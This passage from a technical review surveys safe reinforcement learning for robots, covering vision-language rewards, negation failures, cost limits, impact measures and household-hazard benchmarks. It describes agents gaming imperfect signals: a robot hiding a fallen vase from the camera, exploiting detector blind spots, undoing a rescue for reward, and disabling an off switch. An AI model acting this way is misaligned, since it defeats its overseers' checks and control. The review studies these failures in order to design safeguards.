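The racing return of 31.8 consisted almost entirely of CLIP's bonus, and without it the return was 0.06. The positive score was slightly higher than the danger score of 0.624, so a version without the confidence factor gave a bonus of about 0.1 × 0.63 per step, or 63 over a run. The June paper reports a return of 63.8 for that version. A car could get nearly all of this return without moving. The June paper also credits separate paths with raising the return from 21.6 to 63.9, but without the bonus the two versions differ by less than 0.1.

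None of the cars completed any of the track's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. Across six training methods, average cost was strongly correlated with distance travelled (0.98), so a car that stayed within the budget had mostly just moved less.

The MetaDrive results changed too. The September tests fixed the traffic, started a fresh simulator for every episode and included more training runs at the hardest level. The percentages of catastrophes were:

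| Difficulty | June, no CLIP | June, with CLIP | September, no CLIP | September, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 35 | 14.0 | 32.7 |
| Medium | 41 | 26 | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| Hard | 33 | 31 | 31.6 | 19.4 |

The improvement at medium difficulty disappeared, and a new one appeared at the hardest level. The test scenarios that the June paper describes as unseen came from the training pool in both rounds.

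The new improvement of 12.2 percentage points is unlikely to be pure chance, since its 95% interval runs from 3.2 to 21.8 and nine of ten matched pairs of training runs showed an improvement. It can't come from the multiplier, which CLIP barely affected. The main remaining difference between the two groups of cars is the bonus in the reward. Part of the gain may also come from cars that drove less. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost but also a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. Together, the results from the three difficulty levels don't show that CLIP makes a cost limit work better.

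The racing tests also show that keeping the average cost within a budget is very different from never breaking a prohibition. Over 100 test episodes in the June paper, the average cost was 24.9, just under the budget of 25, but 18 of those episodes had a cost above 25 and 8 had a cost above 100.

### Turning a written rule into a cost

Older systems derived the cost from the sentence itself. In HazardWorld, a grid world and robot simulator with written rules, Yang and colleagues trained a network to translate each rule into a mask and a number called the budget. The mask marks the forbidden cells in the agent's 7-by-7-cell view. A rule that allows walking on lava "only up to 5 times" should give a mask over the lava and a budget of 5. A second network receives the mask, the budget and a count of how far the agent has exceeded the budget, and chooses the agent's actions.

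The translating network learned from the true masks and budgets for runs in which an agent moved at random. The agent then trained on the costs the network predicted. Yang and colleagues tested the grid-world agent on 197 rules it had never seen and changed the rewards, so that picking up a key subtracted 3 points instead of adding 3. They report up to 11 times the reward of existing approaches and up to 1.8 times fewer violations. One of those approaches fed the rule and the view into a single network, which had to learn how they were related. Because the masks are separate from the policy, the program can also combine several rules by adding their masks, without retraining the agent.

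This design avoids most of the trouble with negation because every sentence enters through an input reserved for prohibitions. The network can therefore treat "Do not enter the blue square" as a reference to the blue square. It still has to identify the right object and number, but it doesn't have to distinguish prohibitions from instructions to do something.

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, went further and used similarity to detect violations. GPT-3.5 first shortens the rule to its essential content. A smaller language model then turns the rule into an embedding $h_c$ and a written description of the agent's current situation into an embedding $h_o$. The predicted cost is

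$$\hat c=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\cos(h_c,h_o)>T\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with a threshold $T$ of 0.4 in a grid world and 0.55 in a robot simulator. A multiplier then keeps the total of these predicted costs near the budget.

Affirmation bias is harmless here and may even help, because the rule "don't step on lava" should closely match the description of an agent standing on lava, and that match triggers the cost. After fine-tuning, 89.8% of the violations the system reported were real, and it caught 98.0% of all real violations. In a grid filled with lava except for one winding path, agents broke the rule 3.2 times per episode, compared with 6.8 without the GPT-3.5 step. Asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether the agent had broken the rule worked less well.

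However, a program generated the descriptions by filling in templates with the agent's observations and actions, so no model had to recognise lava in a picture. The results show that language models can match a rule to a description of a violation. A household robot would first need an accurate description of its camera images.

More recent work changes how the system obtains the costs. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, infer the rules from examples of good and bad behaviour instead of asking a person to write them. Each rule has its own cost and budget. They also optimise for the worst outcomes as well as the average, which addresses rare episodes with very high costs. They tested the idea only in a text-based navigation game. *SafeDojo* estimates reward and cost from runs in a world model, a network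 that predicts the results of a robot's actions. In principle, a robot could then make its early mistakes in the model instead of in a real room.

### Why "never" and "not after" need memory

HazardWorld includes a rule against walking on water after walking on grass. Suppose one agent crosses grass and then water, while another crosses water and then grass, and both spend one step on each surface. Only the first agent breaks the rule. If the cost depends only on the current frame, both agents have the same total, the cost of a grass frame plus the cost of a water frame, so no choice of these two costs can distinguish the agents. Discounting would make earlier steps count more, but the total would then depend on when each crossing happens as well as on the order.

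A single remembered fact is enough to solve this. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the agent stood on grass at any step before $t$, and 0 otherwise. The cost is then

$$c_t=m_t\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{on water at step }t]$$

where the last factor is 1 when the agent is on water and 0 when it isn't. The first agent has a total of 1 and the second a total of 0, so a budget of zero forbids exactly what the rule forbids.

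The agent needs the same information as the program that computes the cost. An agent at the water's edge can't obey the rule if its input is the same whether or not it has walked on grass. Yang and colleagues therefore added an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, to the part that produces the mask. Once the agent has walked on grass, water appears in the mask, and the policy receives the mask as part of its input.

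For "never enter the red zone", the cost total already keeps some record of past violations. If one frame in the red zone adds 1 to the total and the limit is zero, later frames at the door can't offset the violation, whereas they could if a single reward covered everything.

A limit on a per-frame cost still leaves an incentive to hide a fallen vase, because the cost stops accumulating when the vase leaves view. With a cost of 1 for each frame that shows the vase fallen, a fall at step 20 leads to a total of 10 if the robot has pushed the vase behind a cupboard by step 30, and 80 if the vase stays in view until step 100.

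The program could instead record the first fall and count it once. Hiding the vase afterwards would not change the cost, and $J_C$ would be the share of runs in which the vase fell. A budget of 0.1 would therefore allow the vase to fall in at most 10% of runs. This method would fail if the robot blocked the camera before the fall, because the program would not detect it.

Limits can also express some prohibitions that no single reward can, such as the earlier example from Abel and colleagues, which forbids only the policy that takes the second action in both states. Suppose the agent spends ten steps in each state whatever it does, all policies earn the same reward, and each use of the second action costs 1. The forbidden policy costs 20 and the others cost 0 or 10, so a budget of 15 excludes only the forbidden one. This works because a limit can treat every policy under the budget alike,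 whereas a reward always gives two actions twice the weight of one.

### When the detector is wrong

A limit applies to the violations that a program counts, which may not be the ones that happen. Let a detector catch a share $h$ of the red steps and raise a false alarm on a share $f$ of the others. For a run of $N$ steps with $V$ of them in the red zone, the expected count is

$$hV+f(N-V)$$

If $h=0.9$, $f=0.02$ and a run lasts 100 steps, the detour has a count of 2.0 and the shortcut with three red steps has a count of 4.6. No behaviour can meet a budget of zero, since even a robot that stands still triggers two false alarms per run. The penalty would grow without limit and outweigh the reward. A budget of 5 would allow the shortcut every time. A budget of 2 would work, but the designer has to know the false alarm rate to choose it, so the problem of choosing a weight has been replaced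 by the problem of choosing a budget.

Using CLIP's raw danger score as the cost would be worse still. At 0.62 per frame, a 1,000-step run would total about 620 whatever the car does, against a budget of 25. The score differs by less than 0.02 across the displayed racing frames, so a threshold like the one Lou and colleagues use would have to fall within a narrow range.

The errors also depend on what the agent does. If a detector misses the paint whenever the robot's shadow covers it, the robot incurs no cost for crossing the paint in shadow, and training will favour doing so. The 98.0% that Lou and colleagues measured doesn't show what would happen if an agent came to prefer the situations in the other 2%. False alarms are less dangerous. Lou and colleagues suspect that false alarms made some of their agents more cautious than agents trained on the true costs.

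In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (October 2026), Tetteh and Fleming tested what their own CLIP score responds to. They recorded racing cars that had never trained on the score and compared frames before 130 collisions with collision-free moments in the same episodes. The score, called the confidence factor, normally drops as a frame matches the safe captions by a smaller margin. It began to drop about 20 steps before contact, which looks like the early warning they had hoped for.

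But the drop was large when the obstacles were far away (1.37 standard deviations) and small when they were near (0.34, which could be chance). With the original model and captions, similarity to the danger captions didn't rise before a collision either. In the September tests, the danger score was also lower on average in frames shortly before contact than in other collision-free frames. Tetteh and Fleming think the score mostly measures how much a frame looks like a racing car on a track, since that is what the captions have in common. A car that has turned off course looks less like this scene and is also more likely to hit something soon.

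Their test of negation is the most relevant to reward prompts. They negated the four safe captions, so that the captions described bad driving, and scored the same frames again. The pattern should have changed a great deal if CLIP handled negation correctly. But the score still dropped by 0.51 standard deviations before a collision, compared with 0.53 for the original captions, and the two scores had an average correlation of 0.95 within an episode. Captions about unrelated scenes did reverse the pattern. The test shows affirmation bias on frames from moving agents, in a score that researchers had already used to train agents. This makes it stronger evidence for robots than the results from photograph collections, although it doesn't show what an agent would learn from the negated captions.

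The camera also mattered. On the racing track, the driver's view showed a clear drop before collisions, but two overhead views of the same moments didn't. In another simulator, where a robot has to reach a goal, only the overhead views showed a clear change, also a drop. A designer who checks a detector with one camera can't assume it works with another.

A lower collision rate wouldn't reveal such a fault. In the hardest MetaDrive setting, Tetteh and Fleming trained cars with the confidence factor fixed at a constant, so it carried no information about the current frame. The catastrophe rate for these cars differed from that of cars trained with the real factor by 1.6 percentage points, which chance could easily explain.

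Some of these problems are visible before training. In the original CLIP model, a safe caption was on average as similar to a danger caption as to another safe one (0.883 in both cases), so the two scores had little room to differ. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the eight captions with two less similar labels, the danger score did rise before collisions. The designer of the hallway robot could compare "a vase knocked over" with "a vase standing upright" in the same way, then score recordings of real falls made with the camera the robot will use.

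## Side effects that no prompt mentions

Negative goals and cost limits both require someone to name the forbidden outcome in advance. Amodei, Olah and colleagues argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that this may not be feasible. In their example, a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water on the way. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise knocking it over. But the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and a designer is unlikely to think of everything. Anything the reward leaves out has no value in training, so destroying it is worthwhile if that makes the robot even slightly faster.

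Real machines have this problem too. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces, kept cleaning and smeared them around the house. *RedVLA* (2026), which looks for dangerous behaviour in vision-language-action models, describes robot arms that knocked over wine bottles while moving a bowl to a plate. The instruction didn't mention the bottles, so even a robot that understood every word would not have been told to avoid them.

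Amodei and colleagues suggest penalising change in general. They expect side effects to be bad on average, because the world as it stands may already reflect what people prefer. An impact measure turns this idea into a penalty. It needs a baseline state $s'$, which represents the world without the robot's interference, and a measure $d$ of how far the actual state departs from it. Krakovna and colleagues write the total reward for a step as

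$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

### Counting the states a robot can no longer reach

Krakovna and colleagues measure departure by lost options. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It is 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $y$ and 0 if it can't, or a number in between if the measure discounts long journeys. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states in the set $S$:

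$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Suppose that only two things in the hallway can vary. The robot is at the start or at the door, and the vase is whole or broken, which makes four states. A robot that has done nothing can still reach all four, since it could go to the door and could break the vase at any time. A robot at the door with the vase whole can also reach all four, so its penalty is 0. Once the vase is broken, the two states with a whole vase are out of reach, and the penalty is

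$$d_{RR}=\frac{1+1+0+0}{4}=0.5$$

If the robot loses one point per step, and the direct path takes 20 steps while the detour takes 30, then breaking the vase saves 10 points. A robot that receives the penalty once will take the detour if $0.5\beta>10$, so $\beta$ must be above 20. The calculation would be the same for a mirror or a laptop, and the designer doesn't need to have thought of any of these objects.

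A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. The penalty reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred more. Relative reachability is better, but it only partly solves the problem in this example. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so the first adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. Because every state counts equally, a robot that has already broken a few vases has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights for the states from human feedback, but that would again require asking people what they care about.

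### Choosing the baseline state

Measuring side effects against the starting state, the obvious baseline, also penalises changes that the robot didn't cause. This gives the robot a reason to stop a child from eating the biscuits on the hall table.

Krakovna and colleagues' inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. The child would eat the biscuits in that case too, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But suppose the robot's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the vase would have fallen off the end and broken. The robot is therefore penalized for as long as the vase stays intact, and it can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

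The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the state that would have followed if the robot had skipped only its latest action. The penalty for the rescue applies once, in the same step that earns the reward, and the robot gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But this baseline can miss delayed damage. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole after that step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also has a vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate both states forward with the robot idle and compare the results.

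They tested the baselines in grid worlds, with 20 training runs for each setting. The agent never saw the score below, which is 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the unsafe one. In the box test, the agent can push a box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere recoverable. The results for relative reachability with discounting were:

| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction from the last step |
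|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a person's sushi on the belt | 0.8 | fails (0) | passes | passes |
| Rescue a vase and leave it off the belt | 0.98 | passes | fails (0) | passes |
| Keep a box out of the corner | 0 | passes | passes | passes |

The agent with no penalty already did well in the sushi and vase tests, so those tests mainly show how a badly chosen baseline causes harm. Only the box test shows a penalty preventing damage. The experimenters chose the weight $\beta$ separately for each test by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score. A designer who hasn't thought of the vase can't tune $\beta$ this way, because the hidden score depends on what happens to the vase.

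All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely stop. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if a robot's gripper opens when it receives no command, a vase in its hand breaks in the baseline too, so the robot gets no penalty for dropping it.

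### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions that have nothing to do with its task. For each one, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the highest total reward it could still collect under function $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then pays for any action that changes these totals compared with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

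$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9 and there are two auxiliary goals. One gives a point for every step in which the vase is whole, and the other gives a point for every step the robot spends at its starting position. While the robot is at the start, doing nothing has a value of 10 points under each goal. If it steps away, it can return one step later, so it misses one point and the value under the position goal falls to 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1. If it reaches out and knocks over the vase, it keeps only the current point, and the value under the vase goal falls to 1. Dividing these drops by 20 gives penalties of 0.045$\lambda$ for stepping away and 0.45$\lambda$ for breaking the vase.

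This example includes a goal about the vase, which a designer might not have thought of. Turner and colleagues instead drew the auxiliary functions at random, usually 30, and found that five were enough in their box test. They think this works because the value an agent can attain under one goal tends to rise and fall with the value it can attain under others. A broken machine or a box stuck in a corner makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including those the designer forgot.

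Turner and colleagues compared several agents in five grid worlds. Their agent behaved as desired in all five when it used the stepwise baseline and a model for simulating future steps. Relative reachability, which they ran with the inaction baseline, failed two, because its agent put the rescued vase back on the belt in one and disabled an off switch in the other. A measure that penalises only losses doesn't discourage the agent from disabling the switch, because an agent that stays on can achieve more. They therefore penalise gains as well. They expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with their baseline and this change, so the results are better evidence about these two choices than about whether to measure goals or states.

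Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also discourages useful changes, such as clearing a blocked hallway. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes.

### Results in larger environments

Relative reachability compares every pair of states, and even a modest video game has far too many pairs to compare. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test and noted that neither measure was yet ready for environments of that size. SafeLife is a grid game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to fixed rules. The agent earns points for building or removing certain cells but none for sparing the green patterns in its way, and it can disturb a changing pattern just by walking past.

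Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted attainable utility to this game. Their agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the program collected pictures of the screen. A neural network then learned to compress each picture into a single number, and that number served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how to raise it and another 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. Relative to the same learning algorithm without a penalty, the results were:

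| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Build cells while new ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about the same |

A plain penalty for any difference from the starting screen did better than this on side effects when the task was to remove cells, and also in the building task with more green patterns, but it earned less reward in both. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. The weakness of the starting-state baseline therefore also appears in a much larger world.

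These are the best results for an impact measure outside toy problems, but it isn't clear why the method works so well with one arbitrary number as its auxiliary reward. Four or eight auxiliary rewards gave poor results, the opposite of what the grid worlds had suggested. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty may also have helped the agent learn the task itself. They tested the agents on their training levels, but the penalty also reduced side effects in separate runs with a new level every episode. The penalty weight $\lambda$ ended at 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and above that it stopped moving.

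### Inferring preferences from an intact vase

Impact measures ignore who put a vase in a hallway and why. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of information to infer what people want. If people have walked through the hallway for months and the fragile vase in the middle is still whole, they have probably been avoiding it.

This evidence can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase breaks it on one walk in ten, and a careful person breaks it on one walk in a hundred. The vase survives 30 walks with probability $0.9^{30}\approx0.04$ in a careless household and $0.99^{30}\approx0.74$ in a careful one. If a robot starts with even odds and the vase survives, it should be only 52% confident that the household cares after one walk, but about 95% confident after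 30.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm does this for a whole set of preferences. It describes a person's reward as $\theta^{T}f(s)$, where $f(s)$ lists features of a state and $\theta$ gives their weights. It assumes that people usually choose actions with higher reward, but not always. It then adds up the probability of every past sequence of states and actions $\tau$ that could have led to the state $s_0$ in which the robot finds the room, and picks the weights that make this state most likely:

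$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\,\ln\sum_{\tau\text{ ending in }s_0}p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

The robot then maximises a combination of these weights and its own task reward. In a grid world with a vase on the direct route, the robot went around it. In another test, with a toy train moving along a track, a robot penalised for any departure from the starting features immediately broke the train to keep it in place, but Shah and colleagues' robot left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues had expected the method to interfere with such changes because it relies on the starting state. It didn't here, because the train's position didn't help explain the state of the room and so got no weight.

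Inference can also permit changes that an impact measure would penalise. In a third test, the train needed a new battery to keep running, and the robot's reward covered only reaching a door. A robot using relative reachability let the train stop, because the measure treated using up a battery as a side effect. Shah and colleagues' robot inferred from the running train and the one battery already used that somebody wanted the train to run, so it supplied the next battery. This helped here, but Shah and colleagues admit that a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one it was given.

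The method failed when the vase was far from any route the person would have taken. A vase in an unused corner survives whether or not anybody cares about it, so its survival was no evidence that the person cared, and the robot broke it. When the robot was unsure where the person had started, it considered routes that passed the vase, and it then avoided the vase.

The larger limitation is that the robot could infer that broken vases are bad only because the designers had already listed "number of broken vases" among the features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the handwritten list with features learned by a neural network, and trained another network to simulate backwards from the observed state. They tested this on the movements of simulated bodies, such as balancing on one leg, not on rooms with fragile objects. They also note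 that a messy room may only mean that its owner is too busy to clean it.

### Scoring how much the picture has changed

A vision-language model could help with a different difficulty. The grid-world agents learn from the complete state of their world, whereas a household robot has only pictures. With $v_t$ as the embedding of the current frame and $v_0$ that of the first, the simplest impact measure for pictures is

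$$d(s_t;s_0)=1-\cos(v_t,v_0)$$

The penalty involves no sentence, so the encoder's trouble with "not" doesn't matter. But the baseline is the starting state, including anything wrong with it, and the robot appears in the frame. Suppose a frame consists of 20 equally strong features, one of which is the robot's position. When the robot reaches the door, 19 of the 20 still match and the penalty is 0.050. If the vase has also fallen, which adds a feature for something lying on its side, the penalty rises to 0.073. Reaching the door therefore adds about twice as much to the penalty as knocking over the vase.

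In a simulator, the program could leave the robot out of both pictures. It could also run a second copy of the hallway in which the robot stays idle, so that the child eats the biscuits in both. The penalty would then be 0 at the door with the vase upright and 0.025 with the vase on its side. A real home has no second copy, but a world model like the one in *SafeDojo* could predict what would happen if the robot stayed idle. Every prediction error would then count as a side effect.

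Visual change is also a poor guide to harm. Drawing the curtains changes a picture more than cracking a vase does. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) measured the internal responses of vision-language-action models to about 1,500 videos in which a hazard leads to visible harm. The responses grew stronger near the harmful moment, but controlling for motion and changes in appearance reduced the difference to about a third of its original size, which suggests that much of the apparent sensitivity to harm was a response to visual change.

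One way to estimate harm more closely is to learn which changes are irreversible. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) refers to earlier work in which models learn this from the order of observations. Recordings show vases breaking but never reassembling, whereas they show doors both opening and closing. If a model can always tell which of two pictures came first, the change between them probably can't be undone.

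A contrastive model could also supply the auxiliary goals for attainable utility. The goals could be affirmative sentences, such as "a vase standing on a table" or "a tidy hallway", with their CLIP scores as auxiliary rewards. The robot would be penalized for actions that change how high it could still raise these scores, but it wouldn't try to raise them. Turner and colleagues speculated in 2019 that a few auxiliary goals related to the task would be enough, and the SafeLife agent already took its auxiliary reward from pictures. A generative model could write the sentences after seeing the first frame, so the designer wouldn't have to think of the vase. However, the robot would have to learn how high it can raise each score, and learning this for a single reward took the SafeLife agent a million steps.

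### Asking a model what was damaged

A program could also show a generative model images of the hallway from before and after a run and ask what was damaged. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) tests part of this ability with 1,756 multiple-choice questions about pairs of images that always differ. Eleven recent models scored between 35.8% and 89.6%. The four models that did worst on subtle visual changes relative to content changes answered "no difference" for 48% to 81% of the subtle ones. A robot trained with a judge that misses subtle changes could learn to cause damage that is hard to see.

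The published errors of *Guardian* (2025), a model for detecting failed robot manipulations, include failing to notice that an object was upside down. A judge has to notice something similar to detect a toppled vase. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) likewise found that models struggled with subtle differences that people could see.

Comparing only the first and last pictures would also miss temporary damage. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that puts an apple on a dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards, so the final scene looks fine. *STAR* (2025), a system for recovering from failures, samples about ten frames from a short task and checks them with GPT-4 Vision. In the hallway, ten frames would show a vase that the robot knocks over and leaves on the floor, but could easily miss one that it knocks over and stands up again.

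Nobody appears to have published work on an agent trained on a vision-language model's judgement of change or damage. The closest work is *ReCoVLA* (2026), in which a vision-language model diagnoses why a robot failed at its task and a fixed program turns the diagnosis into a reward for recovering. *ReCoVLA* covers ten kinds of failure in sorting vegetables, throwing away cans and tidying a toolbox, but all are failures at the task itself rather than side effects. It still suggests a sensible division of labour between model and program, because the program rejects any diagnosis it can't convert into a valid reward.

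### Household robots and hazards nobody mentioned

Several recent benchmarks measure how often robots cause harm that their instructions don't mention. Lu and colleagues built 161 household scenarios with 388 risks, such as a stove left on after cooking or a bottle of oil on the stove. Models from the first half of 2025 planned the robot's actions step by step from camera images. With a general reminder to consider safety hazards, Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 66.5% of the tasks but only 27.3% safely. When the prompt told it to list the risks before planning, it completed 49.1% of the tasks and 29.8% safely. Listing the risks therefore cut unsafe completions by about half but added few safe ones.

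Lu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly fail to recognize the risks. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, cites another benchmark in which agents recognized hazards but still made unsafe plans. A better judge of damage would help models that miss hazards, but agents that recognize a hazard and ignore it need a reward or a limit that steers them away from it. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests recognition separately by asking models to detect unsafe actions in videos of household robots.

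Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, measure damage from the physics of a simulator. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses some of it through excessive force, extreme temperatures or contact with liquids. For force, the loss at each step is

$$d_{\text{mech}}=\Lambda\,\max(\varepsilon-E,\,0)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the load on the object, $E$ the load it can bear and $\Lambda$ how quickly it breaks beyond that. A vase would have a low $E$ and a high $\Lambda$.

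GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, was tested on eight tasks without further training. On average, it succeeded in 60% of runs, but in only 11% without damaging anything. It opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but in only 4% without damage. *RoboPRO* (2026) also counts collisions with objects and furniture separately from success, in both tidy and cluttered scenes.

Balaji and colleagues then subtracted the damage from the task reward in reinforcement learning. The share of runs that succeeded without damage rose from 13% to 33% for putting a cereal box on a shelf, and from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water. With a robot trained from scratch, it rose from almost 0% to over 80% for placing a plate. These are large gains for a penalty that doesn't mention any particular accident. The penalty also needs no baseline, because it measures harm instead of change, so the robot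 isn't penalized for gently moving a chair.

The designer still has to set the thresholds for every object by hand. Balaji and colleagues think that language and vision-language models could do much of this work. Asking such a model once whether a vase is fragile is easier than asking it in every frame whether the vase is damaged. People can check the answer before training, and the robot can't change it by blocking the camera.

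### Necessary changes and hidden damage

The usual objection to impact measures is that useful work also changes the world. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which relative reachability penalizes much like breaking a vase. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the weight $\beta$ can distinguish the two cases. In the four-state example, the shortcut past the vase saved 10 points, so $\beta$ had to be above 20. If an omelette earns 50 points and breaking the eggs carries the same penalty of 0.5 before weighting, $\beta$ has to stay below 100. Any value between 20 and 100 protects the vase and allows the omelette, but if the omelette earns only 8 points, no value does both. With a vision-language reward, the designer would also have to work out how many points of similarity each task is worth before choosing $\beta$.

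Hidden damage is harder to deal with. If the robot pushes the vase behind a cupboard, a change score registers that the vase is gone but not whether it broke. More cameras help a little, but a simulator helps more because it tracks the condition of objects that no camera shows. Balaji and colleagues' interface displays the health of a wine bottle that has fallen behind the furniture. A robot trained with this signal would be penalized for damaging the bottle even though the bottle is out of its camera's view.

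They also tested whether such training carries over to a real robot arm. They collected human demonstrations of two tasks in the simulator, removed those that caused damage, and trained the arm to imitate the rest. It behaved unsafely in 15% of 20 real trials, compared with 75% for an arm trained on demonstrations that people recorded without seeing the damage. However, these robots were given the positions of the objects and didn't have to find them in camera images.

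The simulator detects only the kinds of damage that someone has modelled. A robot that throws an unopened letter into the recycling applies no excessive force, heat or water to it, so the letter's health value does not drop. Relative reachability would penalise the loss once the bin has been emptied, but only if the state of the world includes the letter.

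## Whether larger models and text-generating models follow prohibitions

Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to overcome most of CLIP's limitations as a reward model. Their results supported this, since only the largest of the four CLIP models they tested taught a simulated humanoid to kneel. But kneeling is an affirmative goal. For a prohibition to work, the model has to detect the forbidden thing in the image, and the wording of the prompt has to make that thing lower the score. A larger model might be better at detecting the forbidden thing and still not lower the score when a negated prompt rules it out.

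### Contrastive models of different sizes

Alhamoud and colleagues ran NegBench's multiple-choice questions, in which one of four sentences is true of an image, on CLIP models of three sizes. An appendix gives these percentages of correct answers, where guessing would give 25%:

| Parameters | COCO | VOC2007 | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 24.3 | 27.0 | 44.6 |
| 307 million | 22.4 | 23.7 | 36.5 |
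| 632 million | 32.1 | 38.3 | 37.0 |

They conclude that larger models don't handle negation better, although their figures are mixed. The largest model beat the smallest by 8 points on COCO and 11 on VOC2007, but lost by 8 points on the synthetic images. Even at its best, it was wrong more often than right. SigLIP and AIMV2, newer models that also compare separate embeddings, did no better than the ordinary CLIP models, although AIMV2 was among the best of its time on many other tasks.

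The smallest CLIP and a larger one also scored almost the same in Park and colleagues' test, which uses one sentence and two patches of the same photograph. This setup is closer to how a reward model is used.

*VLM-RL*, the driving system that adds a score for a clear road and subtracts a score for a collision, gives a more encouraging result. Huang, Sheng and colleagues compared CLIP models of several sizes in this system. The largest model's output changed sharply at a collision, while the smallest model's stayed flat. However, the cars trained with these models did not drive steadily better as model size increased. This may be because the program converts a very narrow range of scores into a target speed, and a range that suits one model may not suit another.

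The results from NegBench and *VLM-RL* are compatible, because *VLM-RL* describes the collision affirmatively and NegBench tests denials. In Kim and colleagues' formula, the forbidden thing raises a frame's score by $\alpha\beta$, where $\alpha$ is its amount in the image and $\beta$ is its weight in the prompt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a larger model raises $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.4. If the prompt is "two cars have collided" and $\beta$ is 0.8, a collision raises the score by 0.32 instead of 0.08, so subtracting the score gives a much clearer penalty. If the prompt says "no collision", affirmation bias might leave $\beta$ at 0.2. A collision then raises the score by 0.08 instead of 0.02, so in this example the larger model makes the negated prompt work worse, although it improves the subtracted goal.

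### Generative models and questions with "not"

Rocamonde and colleagues' hope now depends mostly on generative vision-language models. One such model, LLaVA, clearly outperformed CLIP on Alhamoud and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about natural and synthetic images. LLaVA gets its visual input from a CLIP image encoder, so the encoder's output must contain much of the information needed to answer these questions. However, LLaVA uses separate vectors for the patches of an image, while CLIP compares a single summary vector with a sentence. Alhamoud and colleagues think LLaVA's advantage comes from its language model, which learned from ordinary text with many negations instead of from captions.

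They also note that LLaVA can't search a large photograph collection because it handles one image at a time. This hardly matters for a reward, which only requires scoring one frame against one prompt.

*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, and its results are less encouraging. The researchers used GPT-4o to negate questions about images, documents and charts, which produced 7,379 questions with two choices each. For example, "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?", and the correct and incorrect answers were swapped. In a sample of 100 questions, the researchers found that GPT-4o had negated 97 correctly.

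Across 20 models, accuracy fell by an average of 29.7 percentage points when the question contained a negation. People answered 89% of a sample of 100 negated questions correctly, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge. The paper names Qwen2-VL-72B as the best model, with 72.7%, but its table lists Molmo-72B at 74.5%.

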